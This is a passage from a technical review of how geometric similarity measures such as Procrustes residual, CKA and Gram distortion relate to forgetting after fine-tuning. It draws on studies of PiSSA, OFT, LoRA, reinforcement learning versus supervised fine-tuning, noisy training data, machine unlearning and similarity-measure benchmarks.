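PiSSA takes the singular value decomposition of a weight matrix $W_0$ and puts its $r$ largest components into two trainable matrices, $B_0$ and $A_0$. The rest, $W_0-B_0A_0$, stays frozen. The two parts add up to $W_0$, so the model starts out unchanged, but training directly changes the components with the strongest effects on the layer's output. MiLoRA does the same with the smallest components.

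In PEFT-Arena, PiSSA often failed to learn the new subject at all. Three of its four models ended up worse than their base model on the task they had trained for:

| PiSSA model | Base score on its own subject | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | 35.30 | 44.53 |
| Qwen, medicine | 46.36 | 26.16 |
| Llama, mathematics | 27.80 | 0.67 |
| Llama, medicine | 41.44 | 21.17 |

A model whose mathematics score drops from 27.80% to 0.67% after fine-tuning on mathematics is broken, so it is unsurprising that its activations look very different from the base model's. We can learn little from this about the ordinary case, in which a model improves at the subject it was trained on and gets worse at others.

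The shared learning rate may partly explain this. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested LoRA and nine variants over a wide range of learning rates. At their best rates, the methods scored within 1–2% of one another. PiSSA needed a lower rate than LoRA for every model and task, and in one case the rate was ten times lower. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the loss curving more sharply around PiSSA's starting point.

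But Lee and colleagues also ran PiSSA on a 1-billion-parameter model at PEFT-Arena's learning rate, $2\times10^{-4}$, and its mathematics score stayed within about 1.5 points of its best, so something besides the learning rate must have contributed to the collapse. One candidate is the scaling factor on the trained matrices. The PEFT-Arena settings imply a factor of 2, whereas Lee and colleagues used 1, as PiSSA's inventors did. Whatever the cause, the collapse looks more like a feature of the PEFT-Arena runs than of PiSSA in general.

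### Which OFT models entered the averages

OFT's average forgetting is 7.81 in the geometry table and 11.20 in the drift table. Most of the difference comes from block size. The drift table covers all 16 OFT models, with four block sizes from 16 to 128, and the models with larger blocks forgot more. The geometry table presumably contains only four OFT models, since the other four methods account for 16 of its 20 checkpoints.

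The averages for those other methods can be reproduced exactly from one run per model and subject, with LoRA at rank 8 (each added matrix has only eight rows or eight columns), but OFT's can't. Using the same baselines, OFT with blocks of 32 gives 8.93, and even picking the OFT model that forgot least in every case gives 8.06. The 16-model average is 11.27, close to the printed 11.20.

The detailed results also give two general averages for the untouched Llama model on the same benchmarks, 53.03 in the mathematics rows and 56.76 in the medical rows. Its BBH score is 49.75 in one set of rows and 59.28 in the other. The main results table uses 53.03 for both subjects, whereas an earlier workshop version by Huang and colleagues used 56.76 for medicine. The forgetting averages match only if the baseline for medicine is 56.76. Using 53.03 instead would lower each four-run average by 0.93 points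 and leave the order of the methods unchanged.

None of this threatens OFT's position in the geometry table, because 8.93 is still far below LoRA's 15.97. The choice of block size matters more for what one concludes about OFT as a method. These are averages over both models and both subjects, recalculated with the higher baseline:

| Trainable weights in Qwen (OFT / LoRA) | OFT forgetting | LoRA forgetting |
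|---|---|---|
| 8 million / 10 million | 8.50 | 14.50 |
| 18 million / 20 million | 8.93 | 15.97 |
| 36 million / 40 million | 12.80 | 16.81 |
| 72 million / 81 million | 14.83 | 15.53 |

OFT's advantage is 6 to 7 points with the two smaller block sizes but only 0.7 with the largest, although all these models have orthogonal or nearly orthogonal updates. Orthogonality alone therefore can't explain why the small-block models forgot so little. The largest-block models did score higher than LoRA's on the new subject in all four cases, with similar forgetting.

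Comparing the block sizes would also be a good test of the three measures. If changed geometry accounts for forgetting, the residual should rise and CKA should fall as blocks grow from 16 to 128. The comparison stays within a single method, so PiSSA could not inflate the correlation.

### One scale for eight modules

Gram distortion may correlate less well with forgetting than the other measures simply because it has such different typical values in different modules. Under full fine-tuning, it is 0.016 in the query projections of layer 18 and 0.212 in the value projections, a 13-fold difference. The other two measures vary far less:

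| Layer 18 module | Procrustes residual, full fine-tuning | Linear CKA, full fine-tuning | Gram distortion, full fine-tuning | Gram distortion, PiSSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query projection | 0.190 | 0.951 | 0.016 | 0.066 |
| Key projection | 0.201 | 0.966 | 0.049 | 0.169 |
| Value projection | 0.211 | 0.913 | 0.212 | 0.752 |
| MLP output | 0.164 | 0.865 | 0.250 | 0.866 |

Pooling the modules puts all these values on one scale, which makes PiSSA's score in the query projections (0.066) look like a much smaller change than OFT's at the MLP output (0.191), even though PiSSA forgot more than four times as much.

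In the published averages, the five methods' Gram distortions have a Pearson correlation of 0.94 to 0.96 with their forgetting within any single module, but pooling all eight modules lowers it to 0.59. The pooled correlation is still 0.93 for the Procrustes residual and −0.90 for CKA. PiSSA dominates all of these figures, so they aren't evidence that Gram distortion predicts forgetting well. But they suggest that it comes last in the table of correlations largely because of pooling. Huang and colleagues don't discuss this possibility. Ranking the checkpoints within each module before combining the modules would avoid the problem.

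The researchers also don't explain why the query and key scores are so low. One plausible reason is that all query vectors share a large component, which would hide changes in the rest of each vector if the activations weren't centred for this measure. In the earlier example with two groups of vectors, an average cosine of 0.93 would be enough to reduce a score from 0.212 to 0.016. Centring removes such a component from the other two measures, which would explain why they show similar changes in queries and values. This is conjecture until someone reports the average cosines or repeats the calculation with centring.

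The public code doesn't settle this question, because the release notes by Huang and colleagues describe tools for analysing weights but none for the activation measures. It is also unclear how many tokens (rows) each matrix contained. Too few rows push CKA towards 1, although PiSSA's average CKA of 0.44 shows that this bias wasn't overwhelming there.

### What the forgetting score measures

The forgetting measure also has problems. After full fine-tuning on mathematics, Qwen lost 24.27 points on NQ, 8.63 on IFEval and 5.33 on BBH, so NQ accounts for almost two-thirds of its forgetting. NQ scores also vary erratically with block size. The base model scored 26.40, and the OFT models trained on mathematics scored 24.74 with blocks of 32, 2.80 with 64 and 7.81 with 128. The model's factual knowledge probably did not vanish and then partly return as the blocks grew.

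Some of the loss may come from models failing to answer in the expected format. Huang and colleagues also tested some models on WinoGrande, where each question has two possible answers. After full fine-tuning on mathematics, Llama scored 12.71%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, most likely because the scoring program often found no valid answer. The general benchmarks ran with a context length of 1,024 tokens, whereas training allowed responses of up to 8,192, so a model that had learned to reason at length might also have reached the limit before answering.

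Users would still notice a model that no longer answers properly, so this is a kind of damage. But a changed answering habit and lost knowledge could affect the activations very differently, and a single average combines the two.

### Partway back to the base model

Huang and colleagues call their internal analyses empirical diagnostics rather than a complete causal theory of forgetting. They don't use the measures to explain gains on the new subject, which may depend on multi-step reasoning that overall geometry doesn't capture.

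They did, however, create models that would allow a stricter test. Shrinking $Q$ in a trained OFT model reduces the rotation while keeping it a rotation. For small angles, the rotation strength $1-\cos\theta$ is proportional to the square of $Q$'s size, so multiplying $Q$ by $\sqrt\alpha$ leaves a fraction $\alpha$ of the strength. For Qwen trained on mathematics with blocks of 32, the scores were:

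| Fraction of rotation strength | Mathematics | General average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 35.30 | 46.97 |
| 0.1 | 43.10 | 48.21 |
| 0.3 | 45.77 | 48.64 |
| 0.5 | 46.63 | 46.93 |
| 0.7 | 47.40 | 45.28 |
| 0.9 | 45.00 | 44.32 |
| 1 (final model) | 46.93 | 44.37 |

Every row uses the same method, data and base model, so the results differ only because of the size of the update and noise in the benchmarks. The study gives no geometry scores for the intermediate models. At a fraction of 0.3, the activations must already differ from the base model's, but the general average is 1.67 points higher. All three measures record distance from the base model, so they cannot show whether a change is an improvement or a loss.

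The RLVR models raise the same difficulty, because the activation analysis covers only SFT. RLVR training on mathematics raised Qwen's general average with full fine-tuning, OFT and LoRA, and no RLVR model in the benchmark lost more than 5 points. These models would have been valuable examples of successful training with little forgetting.

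## Other comparisons of base and fine-tuned models

Huang and colleagues measured activations only after SFT and in only two layers of each model. Other researchers have compared SFT with reinforcement learning, tracked changes through a model's full depth, and studied faulty training data and training meant to remove knowledge.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They trained some models with SFT and others with reinforcement learning using a right-or-wrong reward, across dozens of settings. At similar accuracy on the new task, the reinforcement learning models kept almost all of their ability on six unrelated benchmarks, while the SFT models lost much more.

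One study compared representations as well as benchmark scores, because formatting errors alone can lower the scores. It ran random Wikipedia paragraphs through the base model and through SFT and reinforcement learning models that had similar accuracy on the new task. Similarity to the base model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT.

These scores are not linear CKA, although a figure caption calls them CKA. They come from CKNNA, a variant that counts only pairs of texts that are close neighbours in both models:

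$$\mathrm{CKNNA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\,(G_0)_{ij}(G_1)_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}(G_0)_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}(G_1)_{ij}^2}}.$$

$G_0$ and $G_1$ are the centred Gram matrices. The mask $\alpha_{ij}$ is 1 if texts $i$ and $j$ are among each other's $k$ nearest neighbours in both models, and 0 otherwise. CKNNA can therefore detect local changes that CKA misses, such as texts changing places within one of two widely separated clusters.

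The formula printed in Shenfeld and colleagues' paper may not be the one that produced their scores. Huh and colleagues, who introduced CKNNA in 2024, use each model's own neighbours in the denominator, so the score falls when pairs stop being neighbours. Suppose each text has ten neighbours in each model, five of them shared, and all inner products between neighbours are equal. The original version gives 0.5, but the printed formula gives 1 because it leaves out every pair that stopped being neighbours. Shenfeld and colleagues also don't state $k$, the layer or how they combined tokens. The gap between 0.94 and 0.56 is still informative because both scores come from the same procedure, but neither can be compared with a CKA value from PEFT-Arena.

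The gap may have more to do with the source of the training answers than with the training algorithm. The model trained on its own answers in reinforcement learning, but in SFT it trained on answers from DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. On the chemistry task, training only on the model's own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as full reinforcement learning. SimPO, which trains on fixed sets of good and bad answers, caused about as much forgetting as SFT. CKNNA scores for these two methods would show whether representations follow the same pattern.

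Shenfeld and colleagues also tested what predicts forgetting in a small image network. They trained it on digits and clothing, then trained it further only to tell odd digits from even ones, and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. The best predictor was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new output probabilities on the digit task. A quadratic function of this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 52% to 55% for the distance activations had moved. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

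This result counts against pointwise movement as a predictor, but not against the Procrustes residual or CKA, because the experiment didn't include any measure that removes rotations.

### Where in the network change occurs

By 2020, researchers had noticed that fine-tuning changes the later layers of BERT, an early transformer, more than the earlier ones. In 2021, Phang, Liu and Bowman used CKA to compare layers within fine-tuned models and found the later layers so alike that removing the top few did not hurt performance.

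Billa tested the pattern in 240 training runs on 15 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, including a state-space model and a recurrent network. Some runs trained models to predict missing or upcoming words, while others used SimCSE or Barlow Twins, which train a model to give similar vectors to two versions of the same sentence. Billa measured the change at seven depths, from 10% of the way through the network to the end, and fitted a straight line to the values. Under ordinary training, the line sloped upwards in 189 of 190 runs, for both Procrustes distance and CKA.

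Change can peak in the middle layers even when its fitted slope across depth is positive. When Billa trained Pythia-160m with SimCSE, the Procrustes distance was 0.13 at the first depth, 1.18 at 40% depth and 0.57 at the end. The fitted slope is clearly positive, but the final layer changed about half as much as the middle ones. Five other Pythia runs with SimCSE or Barlow Twins followed a similar pattern.

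Later layers may change more only because they are closer to the output, where training makes larger updates. To test this, Billa repeated some runs with the equal-step control, which rescales each layer's update to 0.1% of the size of its weights but keeps its direction. If larger updates were the whole explanation, the slope should disappear.

The result depended on the training objective and on how attention and the MLP were connected. In a sequential block, the MLP works on the result of attention. In a parallel block, both read the same input and the model adds their outputs. The table gives the Procrustes slopes for word prediction and SimCSE:

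| Model | Block | Word prediction, ordinary | Word prediction, equal steps | SimCSE, ordinary | SimCSE, equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Sequential | 0.265 | 0.238 | 0.546 | 0.668 |
| OPT-125m | Sequential | 0.208 | 0.296 | 0.332 | −0.233 |
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | 0.513 | 0.605 | 0.849 | −0.006 |
| Pythia-160m | Parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 | 0.418 | −0.106 |
| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.272 | 0.160 | 0.397 | −0.146 |

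Across all the objectives tested, the upward slope remained in 10 of 12 cases with sequential blocks. With parallel blocks, it clearly remained in only 2 of 8 cases, both in CodeGen.

The difference between block types did not hold in larger models, so block design alone can't explain the results. With equal steps and word prediction, the slope was 0.099 in OPT-1.3B and 0.265 in Pythia-1.4B, which means it was now steeper in the parallel model. Billa tested only one model of each type at this size, and the two families also differ in other ways, including their original training data.

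A slope of zero can also be misleading, because change may still depend strongly on depth. With equal steps, the distances for word prediction in Pythia-160m no longer showed an upward trend, but they rose from 0.37 to 0.96 at 40% depth and then fell to 0.48 at the end.

The SimCSE results have a different problem. With equal steps, Pythia's distances were between 1.08 and 1.20 at every depth, and GPT-2's were between 0.97 and 1.13. The maximum is about 1.41, so every layer had changed so much that the distances could vary little with depth. Billa's explanation is that SimCSE barely trains the early layers of these models, so the control amplifies updates that are mostly noise. Over 15,625 steps, updates of 0.1% add up to more than 15 times the size of the weights, although many of them cancel out. These runs are weak evidence about what SimCSE does in ordinary training.

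Billa also reports that the final layer accounts for 98% of the measured change in GPT-2 and 100% in OPT-125m, compared with 41% in BERT-base. These shares come from $1-\mathrm{CKA}$, which understates small changes. For ordinary word prediction in OPT-125m, the Procrustes distance was 0.075 at 90% depth and 0.278 at the final layer. The final layer accounts for 56% of the total Procrustes distance across the seven depths.

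An extra normalisation step may exaggerate the jump further. The standard software for GPT-2 and OPT applies this step to the last recorded activations but not to the earlier ones. If Billa used these default readings, part of the jump could come from the normalisation rather than from the final layer.

The profiles also include a real case in which CKA stayed high despite a sizeable change. After LoRA training with SimCSE, GPT-2 medium had a Procrustes distance of 0.448 at 90% depth but a CKA of 0.982. Billa scales both matrices to norm 1, so growth can't explain this distance, and the change must have been mostly in weak directions. Massive activations could be the reason, since Billa's averages include each text's first token.

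The slope also tended to be steeper for objectives that differed more from the model's original one. Billa measured this difference before any training, by computing how the new and original objectives would each push the final layer's activations on the same texts and comparing the two sets of pushes with Procrustes distance. The rank correlation between this distance and the slope was positive in eight of nine models. Each correlation uses only four or five objectives, so the agreement across models is more convincing than any single correlation.

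How much each layer changed was not a reliable guide to which layers to train. In BERT-base, LoRA matrices worked worse in the most changed layers than in random layers for two of three objectives. In Mamba, a state-space model, they worked better in the most changed layers in five of six comparisons. Spreading the same number of trainable weights over all layers usually worked better than both.

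### Faulty training data

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B on clean data and on deliberately damaged copies. The tasks were classifying the sentiment of reviews, answering questions about a passage, and translating English into French. The researchers damaged 20%, 30% or 40% of the examples by giving them wrong answers, spelling mistakes or grammatical errors. Wrong answers did by far the most harm, as the sentiment results show:

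| Model | Clean data (%) | 40% wrong labels (%) | 40% with spelling errors (%) | 40% with grammatical errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.33 | 75.51 | 90.91 | 91.41 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 94.41 | 57.72 | 94.21 | 94.33 |
| Llama-2-7B | 94.12 | 85.13 | 94.11 | 93.81 |

The researchers compared each model trained on damaged data with the one trained on clean data, not with the base model. They measured the differences with linear CKA and the cosine between each example's two activation vectors after centring. Wrong answers generally caused the largest changes on both measures, mostly in later layers. Attention patterns changed much less.

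The study includes a baseline that most comparisons lack, the CKA between models trained on clean data with different random seeds. This was never below 0.890, whereas the reported range for models trained on damaged data is 0.11 to 0.42. Random variation between clean runs is therefore too small to explain the drop.

The researchers also split the test examples by whether the faulty training had changed the model's prediction. For Qwen2 trained on 40% wrong sentiment labels, CKA at the last layer was lower for examples whose prediction changed (0.260) than for the others (0.612), though 0.612 is still low for examples on which the two models gave the same answer. For Llama-2 on question answering, CKA was slightly higher for the examples whose answers changed.

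Llama-2's accuracy also varied greatly between runs. With 40% wrong sentiment labels, three additional random seeds gave 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. Comparing these runs would be a good test of CKA, because the method and the proportion of wrong labels are the same but only some of the models lost ability. If CKA was also low in the 95.7% run, a low CKA would not be a reliable sign of damage.

### Knowledge that can return after unlearning

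Machine unlearning is meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain training texts. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, tested whether the knowledge was gone by briefly training the unlearned models again. They used CKA to compare the original model with the unlearned and retrained versions.

Their main experiments used Yi-6B and gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to make a model worse at predicting the texts it should forget. They made 100 unlearning requests in a row, covering research abstracts and code, then retrained the model on those texts. The original model's accuracy was 78.9% on the texts it should forget and 65.5% on the texts it should remember.

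| Learning rate | Texts to forget: unlearned (%) | Texts to forget: retrained (%) | Texts to keep: unlearned (%) | Texts to keep: retrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3\times10^{-6}$ | 16.8 | 80.8 | 14.4 | 65.2 |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 9.1 | 80.0 | 6.2 | 65.0 |
| $3\times10^{-5}$ | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.8 |

At the two lower learning rates, accuracy collapsed but CKA stayed high, and retraining restored the model. At the highest rate, CKA remained low and retraining failed. Xu and colleagues therefore interpret high CKA as a sign that knowledge is suppressed rather than erased. In their explanation, small weight changes near the output can ruin a model's predictions while leaving its internal representations largely intact.

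Retraining on the forgotten texts could have taught the knowledge again instead of reviving it. A further experiment makes this less likely as a full explanation. In a Yi-6B model whose accuracy on those texts had fallen from 78.9% to zero, the results depended on the type and amount of retraining data:

| Retraining data, relative to the forgotten texts | Forgotten texts (%) | Texts to keep (%) | Unrelated texts (%) |
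|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.28 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 30% | 75.77 | 11.24 | 6.48 |
| 60% | 77.13 | 45.24 | 38.83 |
| 100% | 79.20 | 75.86 | 65.66 |

Retraining on enough unrelated texts brought accuracy on the forgotten texts back to 65.66%, even though the unrelated texts can't have taught the model the specific content of the forgotten ones. Changing the weights through retraining seems to have been essential. Rewording the prompts, adding a jailbreak prompt, giving examples in the prompt and compressing the weights to 4 bits all left accuracy on the forgotten texts at 0.03% or lower.

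But much of what returned may have been general ability rather than knowledge of particular documents, because the model had also lost ability on texts it was supposed to keep. A model that had never seen the forgotten texts might also predict them fairly well. Training such a model from scratch is expensive, but without one for comparison, the experiment can't show how much specific knowledge survived.

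The link between CKA and recovery may also reflect the size of the weight changes. The run that failed to recover used a learning rate six to ten times that of the other runs. Larger weight changes would probably lower CKA and be harder to undo, even if CKA carried no further information about what the model still knew. A better test would compare unlearned models with equally large weight changes but different CKA scores.

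Xu and colleagues also use mean PCA distance, which is the distance the average activation moves along the original model's first two principal components, averaged over the layers. The Procrustes residual and CKA do not detect this shift because centring the activations removes it.

In the Yi-6B experiments, larger distances went with worse recovery, but this pattern did not hold in other models. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent at the lowest learning rate produced a distance of 1.79, and retraining raised accuracy on the forgotten texts from 0.1% to 73.2%. Another unlearning method, NPO, produced a smaller distance of 1.26 at a much higher learning rate, but retraining raised accuracy only from 20.6% to 43.6%. In Qwen3-14B, accuracy recovered to 77.0% despite a distance of 40.36. The distance isn't divided by the size of the activations, so a threshold chosen for one model has no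 clear meaning in another.

### Comparing scores across studies

The studies differ in which models they compare, which texts they use and how they calculate change:

| Study | Models compared | Texts | Main measures of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Base and fine-tuned | Random Wikipedia paragraphs | CKNNA |
| Billa | Base and fine-tuned | 290 mathematical and relational items | Procrustes distance at norm 1, linear CKA |
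| *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* | Trained on clean and damaged data | Test examples from the same task | Linear CKA, centred cosine |
| Xu and colleagues | Original, unlearned and retrained | Texts to forget, texts to keep, unrelated texts | Linear CKA, PCA measures |

Billa's Procrustes distances leave out overall growth, unlike the residuals in PEFT-Arena, so the two aren't directly comparable. None of the four studies reports Gram distortion.

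The choice of texts affects what a low score means. The Wikipedia paragraphs were unrelated to the tasks that Shenfeld and colleagues trained on, so a change there suggests a broad effect. In the study of faulty data, the probe texts came from the fine-tuning task. A low CKA on those texts shows that the two models learned the task differently, which may have no effect on their other abilities.

The same measure can have very different typical values in different models. Billa trained BERT-base, OPT-125m and GPT-2 medium on ordinary word prediction on Wikipedia. CKA at the final depth was 0.91 in BERT-base after three passes through the data. After one pass, it was 0.92 in OPT-125m and 0.40 in GPT-2 medium. GPT-2's value is lower than PiSSA's average of 0.44 at the MLP output of layer 18, although GPT-2 was only continuing its original kind of training. Billa didn't measure forgetting, so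 these runs don't show whether GPT-2 lost any ability.

Two measures support the upward trend with depth in the smaller models, but Billa used only Procrustes distance for models with more than a billion parameters. Billa also reports that Procrustes and CKA slopes had the same sign in all 226 main runs. The published profiles contradict this in at least two equal-step runs, where the slopes were close to zero. For GPT-2 with SimCSE, the Procrustes slope is −0.006 and the CKA slope is about 0.07.

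CKA, cosine similarity and task accuracy all indicate that wrong answers do more harm. For unlearning, the best evidence that ability can return comes from retraining the model, which doesn't depend on any similarity measure. The evidence for a difference between reinforcement learning and SFT comes from CKNNA alone. Computing the Procrustes residual and debiased CKA for the same models and paragraphs would show whether that difference extends beyond each text's nearest neighbours.

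## Whether changed geometry means lost ability

Using the three measures to explain forgetting relies on an argument that few papers spell out:

1. A model's abilities depend on how its representations are arranged relative to one another.
2. A rotation preserves that arrangement, so it does no harm.
3. The Procrustes residual, CKA and Gram distortion ignore rotations and detect the changes that matter.
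4. A large change on these measures is therefore a sign of lost ability.

Each of these claims is true only under conditions that a fine-tuned model may not meet.

### Rotation and a fixed readout

A model's later layers process activations with weights of their own. The simplest case is a linear readout, which multiplies each activation by a fixed vector $w$. For the four points $(2,0)$, $(-2,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, let $w=(1,0)^\top$, so the readout returns the first coordinate. With $R$ for the quarter turn, the outputs before and after are

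$$X_0w=(2,-2,0,0)^\top,$$
$$X_0Rw=(0,0,-1,1)^\top.$$

The readout used to separate the first two points and now returns 0 for both. Yet none of the three measures registers a change.

The usual reply is that a retrained readout would recover the old outputs. The readout $R^\top w$ does, because $X_0R\,R^\top w=X_0w$. But the same argument applies to changes that the measures count as distortion. If fine-tuning multiplies the activations by any invertible matrix $A$, the readout $A^{-1}w$ also recovers the old outputs.

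| Change to the four points | Outputs of the old readout | Can a new readout recover the old outputs? | Procrustes residual | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, −2, 0, 0 | – | 0 | 1 |
| Quarter turn | 0, 0, −1, 1 | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Vertical stretch by 4 | 2, −2, 0, 0 | Yes | 1.34 | 0.47 |
| Two pairs merge | 0, 0, −1, −1 | No | 1.22 | 0 |

Only the merger destroys information. The stretch has the largest residual, although it doesn't affect this readout at all.

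Unlike other invertible changes, rotations never require larger weights to undo. If fine-tuning shrinks the representations along one direction to a hundredth of their size, a new readout needs weights a hundred times as large in that direction, and these also amplify any noise there.

Whether a change is harmless therefore depends on what can adapt to it. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) use model stitching, which feeds one network's activations through a connecting map into the later layers of another. Their score is the stitched network's accuracy with the best map from a permitted set, divided by the second network's own accuracy. Permitting more maps can make representations that looked different equivalent. Almudévar and Ortega also prove that two representations containing the same information about the input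 support every task equally well, but the proof assumes the best possible readout for each, whereas a fine-tuned model has only the later layers that training gave it.

Fine-tuning also changes the later layers, so they may adapt to a rotation, but perhaps less well for texts outside the narrow task they are trained on. An analyst could test this by stitching the two models together, feeding the fine-tuned model's activations into the base model's later layers first unchanged, then after the best rotation, then after the best linear map. If accuracy on general texts is poor at first but recovers after the rotation, the information survived in coordinates that the base model's later layers could not use well. Feeding the base model's activations into the fine-tuned model's later layers would show whether those layers have adapted to the new coordinates.

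*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* ran an experiment of this kind on separately trained language models. It gave a non-English model a prompt about one country's capital, then replaced the activations at the country's name with an English model's activations for a different country, at every layer from a chosen starting layer to the end. A replacement counted as a success if it raised the probability of the second country's capital, even if that capital did not become the model's answer. Random replacements succeed about half the time.

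Unrotated English activations succeeded less than half the time. After a rotation fitted on unrelated sentences, they succeeded 66% to 85% of the time across five languages, compared with 76% to 98% for activations from the receiving model itself. The researchers chose each language's starting layer partly by how well the rotation worked, which somewhat inflates these figures. With a fixed starting layer, the success rate from English to German was 79.7%.

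The experiment supports both parts of the argument about rotation. The rotated activations were usable, but the unrotated ones were worse than random noise. However, this is an extreme case because separately trained models have unrelated coordinates. A rotation caused by fine-tuning will usually be much smaller.

### How well the measures track behaviour

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested whether similarity measures respond to changes that affect behaviour and ignore those that don't. In one test, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with those that explained the least variance, and then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the activations, to classify film reviews by sentiment. They counted a deletion as detectable once it changed a measure more than retraining BERT from a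 different random seed did.

CKA did not detect the damage until 97% of the components were gone and the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). The Procrustes distance detected it when about 85% of the components were gone and accuracy was 70%.

The formulas explain most of this difference. If the components left after deletion hold a share $p$ of the variance, the Procrustes residual is $\sqrt{1-p}$. CKA is $\sqrt q$, where $q$ is their share of the sum of squared variances. In the earlier example with one strong direction and a hundred weak ones, deleting all the weak directions gives a residual of 0.71 but lowers CKA only to 0.995.

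Ding and colleagues also built a larger benchmark. For each set of representations, they took the one with the best score on some task as the reference. They then correlated each representation's distance from the reference with its shortfall in score. These are the Spearman correlations for language models:

| What varied | Behaviour measured | Procrustes | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed and layer | Probe, question answering | 0.862 | 0.876 |
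| Random seed and layer | Probe, sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 |
| Random seed and deleted components | Probe, sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on HANS | 0.551 | 0.462 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 |

The paper became known for its results favouring Procrustes, which was the more consistent measure. But Procrustes beat CKA on only three of these six tests, and their averages were close, at 0.580 and 0.557.

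The HANS test, the most relevant to fine-tuning, used 100 copies of BERT that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. All had learned to judge whether one sentence implies another and performed similarly on ordinary examples. On HANS, which contains sentence pairs with misleading word overlap, their accuracy ranged from 0% to nearly 60%. Distances between the models' representations of ordinary sentences partly predicted these differences. The last two tests used a similar design with other difficult examples, and neither measure predicted much.

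Using the best-scoring representation as the reference also made the task easier, because every difference in score was then a loss. A base model doesn't always score best, since some models in PEFT-Arena had higher general scores after training than before.

*ReSi*, a later benchmark of 24 similarity measures, found no measure that was best everywhere. Linear CKA ranked first overall for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for networks that process graphs. Procrustes ranked in the top half for all three.

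One of its results is a reason to be cautious about inferring lost ability from changed geometry. For BERT models fine-tuned on sentiment with different seeds, the correlation with differences in accuracy was −0.06 for CKA and −0.14 for Procrustes with both matrices scaled to norm 1. The correlation with differences in the models' output probabilities was 0.48 for CKA and 0.40 for Procrustes. The measures therefore tracked differences in output somewhat, but not differences in accuracy. This was a hard test because models that differ only in their seed tend to have similar accuracy.

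In the same example, keeping overall size sometimes helped. *ReSi* tested whether the measures could distinguish models trained on correct labels from those trained on partly or fully random ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Procrustes scored 0.86 with the original sizes but 0.49 with unit norms, and CKA scored 0.59. The growth term in the PEFT-Arena residual may therefore help detect some kinds of faulty training.

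Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two models' outputs differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. Inferring lost ability from changed geometry is less safe, because different representations can produce the same outputs.

### A large residual with little effect

The cross-lingual study also shows that a large residual can have little effect. Its residuals at layer 8 were 0.79 to 0.93, but they lay mostly outside the target's strongest directions. Its retrieval tests support the same conclusion more directly.

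The researchers rotated each English sentence's activation and looked for the nearest activation in the other model. At layer 8, the nearest one belonged to the correct translation 98% of the time for French and Chinese, and 92% of the time for Arabic. If the two sets of activations have the same overall norm, a residual of 0.79 corresponds to an overall cosine of 0.69, and a residual of 0.93 to a cosine of 0.57. A cosine of this size is enough to identify a translation if the activations of other sentences are much less similar.

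At the final layer, averaged over 36 language pairs, a general linear map with a shift further lowered the mean squared error from 0.689 to 0.439, but retrieval accuracy fell from 88.7% to 81.4%. The researchers suggest that the more flexible map fitted the target better by stretching some directions, which distorted the angles that retrieval depends on.

These results show that the size of a residual isn't enough to establish damage without some evidence about which directions the model uses. A fine-tuned model with a residual of 0.8 may still have lost abilities that these experiments didn't test. Matching a sentence to its translation needs much less detail than answering a difficult question, and the patching experiments only tested whether one fact could influence the next word.

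### Similar changes with different effects

In *Geometric Drift Metrics are Insufficient*, Tonmoy (2026) changed the text encoder E5 in several ways and measured how well it still retrieved relevant documents. Retrieval compares the encoder's final vectors directly, so it is a task where the arrangement of representations should matter most. Contrastive training teaches an encoder to place each query near its matching passage, and masked-word training teaches it to fill in missing words.

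| Change to E5 | Linear CKA | Nearest neighbours kept (%) | MS MARCO (points) | NFCorpus (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive training, LoRA | 0.884 | 60 | −2.1 | −1.4 |
| Random noise in the weights | 0.880 | 57 | −1.3 | −6.6 |
| Contrastive training, all weights | 0.854 | 57 | −2.8 | −1.6 |
| Masked words from Wikipedia, LoRA | 0.820 | 48 | −9.7 | −11.8 |
| Masked words from MS MARCO, LoRA | 0.807 | 43 | −10.2 | −12.7 |

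Tonmoy treats these changes as comparable in size but very different in effect, though their sizes match only loosely. Masked-word training caused the most damage and also had the lowest CKA. On MS MARCO, the ranking by CKA almost perfectly matches the ranking by damage. LoRA contrastive training and random noise are more closely matched, with CKA scores only 0.004 apart, yet noise did almost five times as much damage on NFCorpus. Contrastive training of all the weights also did less damage there than noise, despite its lower CKA.

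BERT is a stronger counterexample to the idea that changed geometry means lost ability. Masked-word training kept 84% of each text's nearest neighbours and improved BERT's NFCorpus retrieval score by 1.2 points, while contrastive training kept only 32% and improved the score by 16 points. BERT was poor at retrieval to begin with, and would have stayed poor if the texts had kept their original arrangement.

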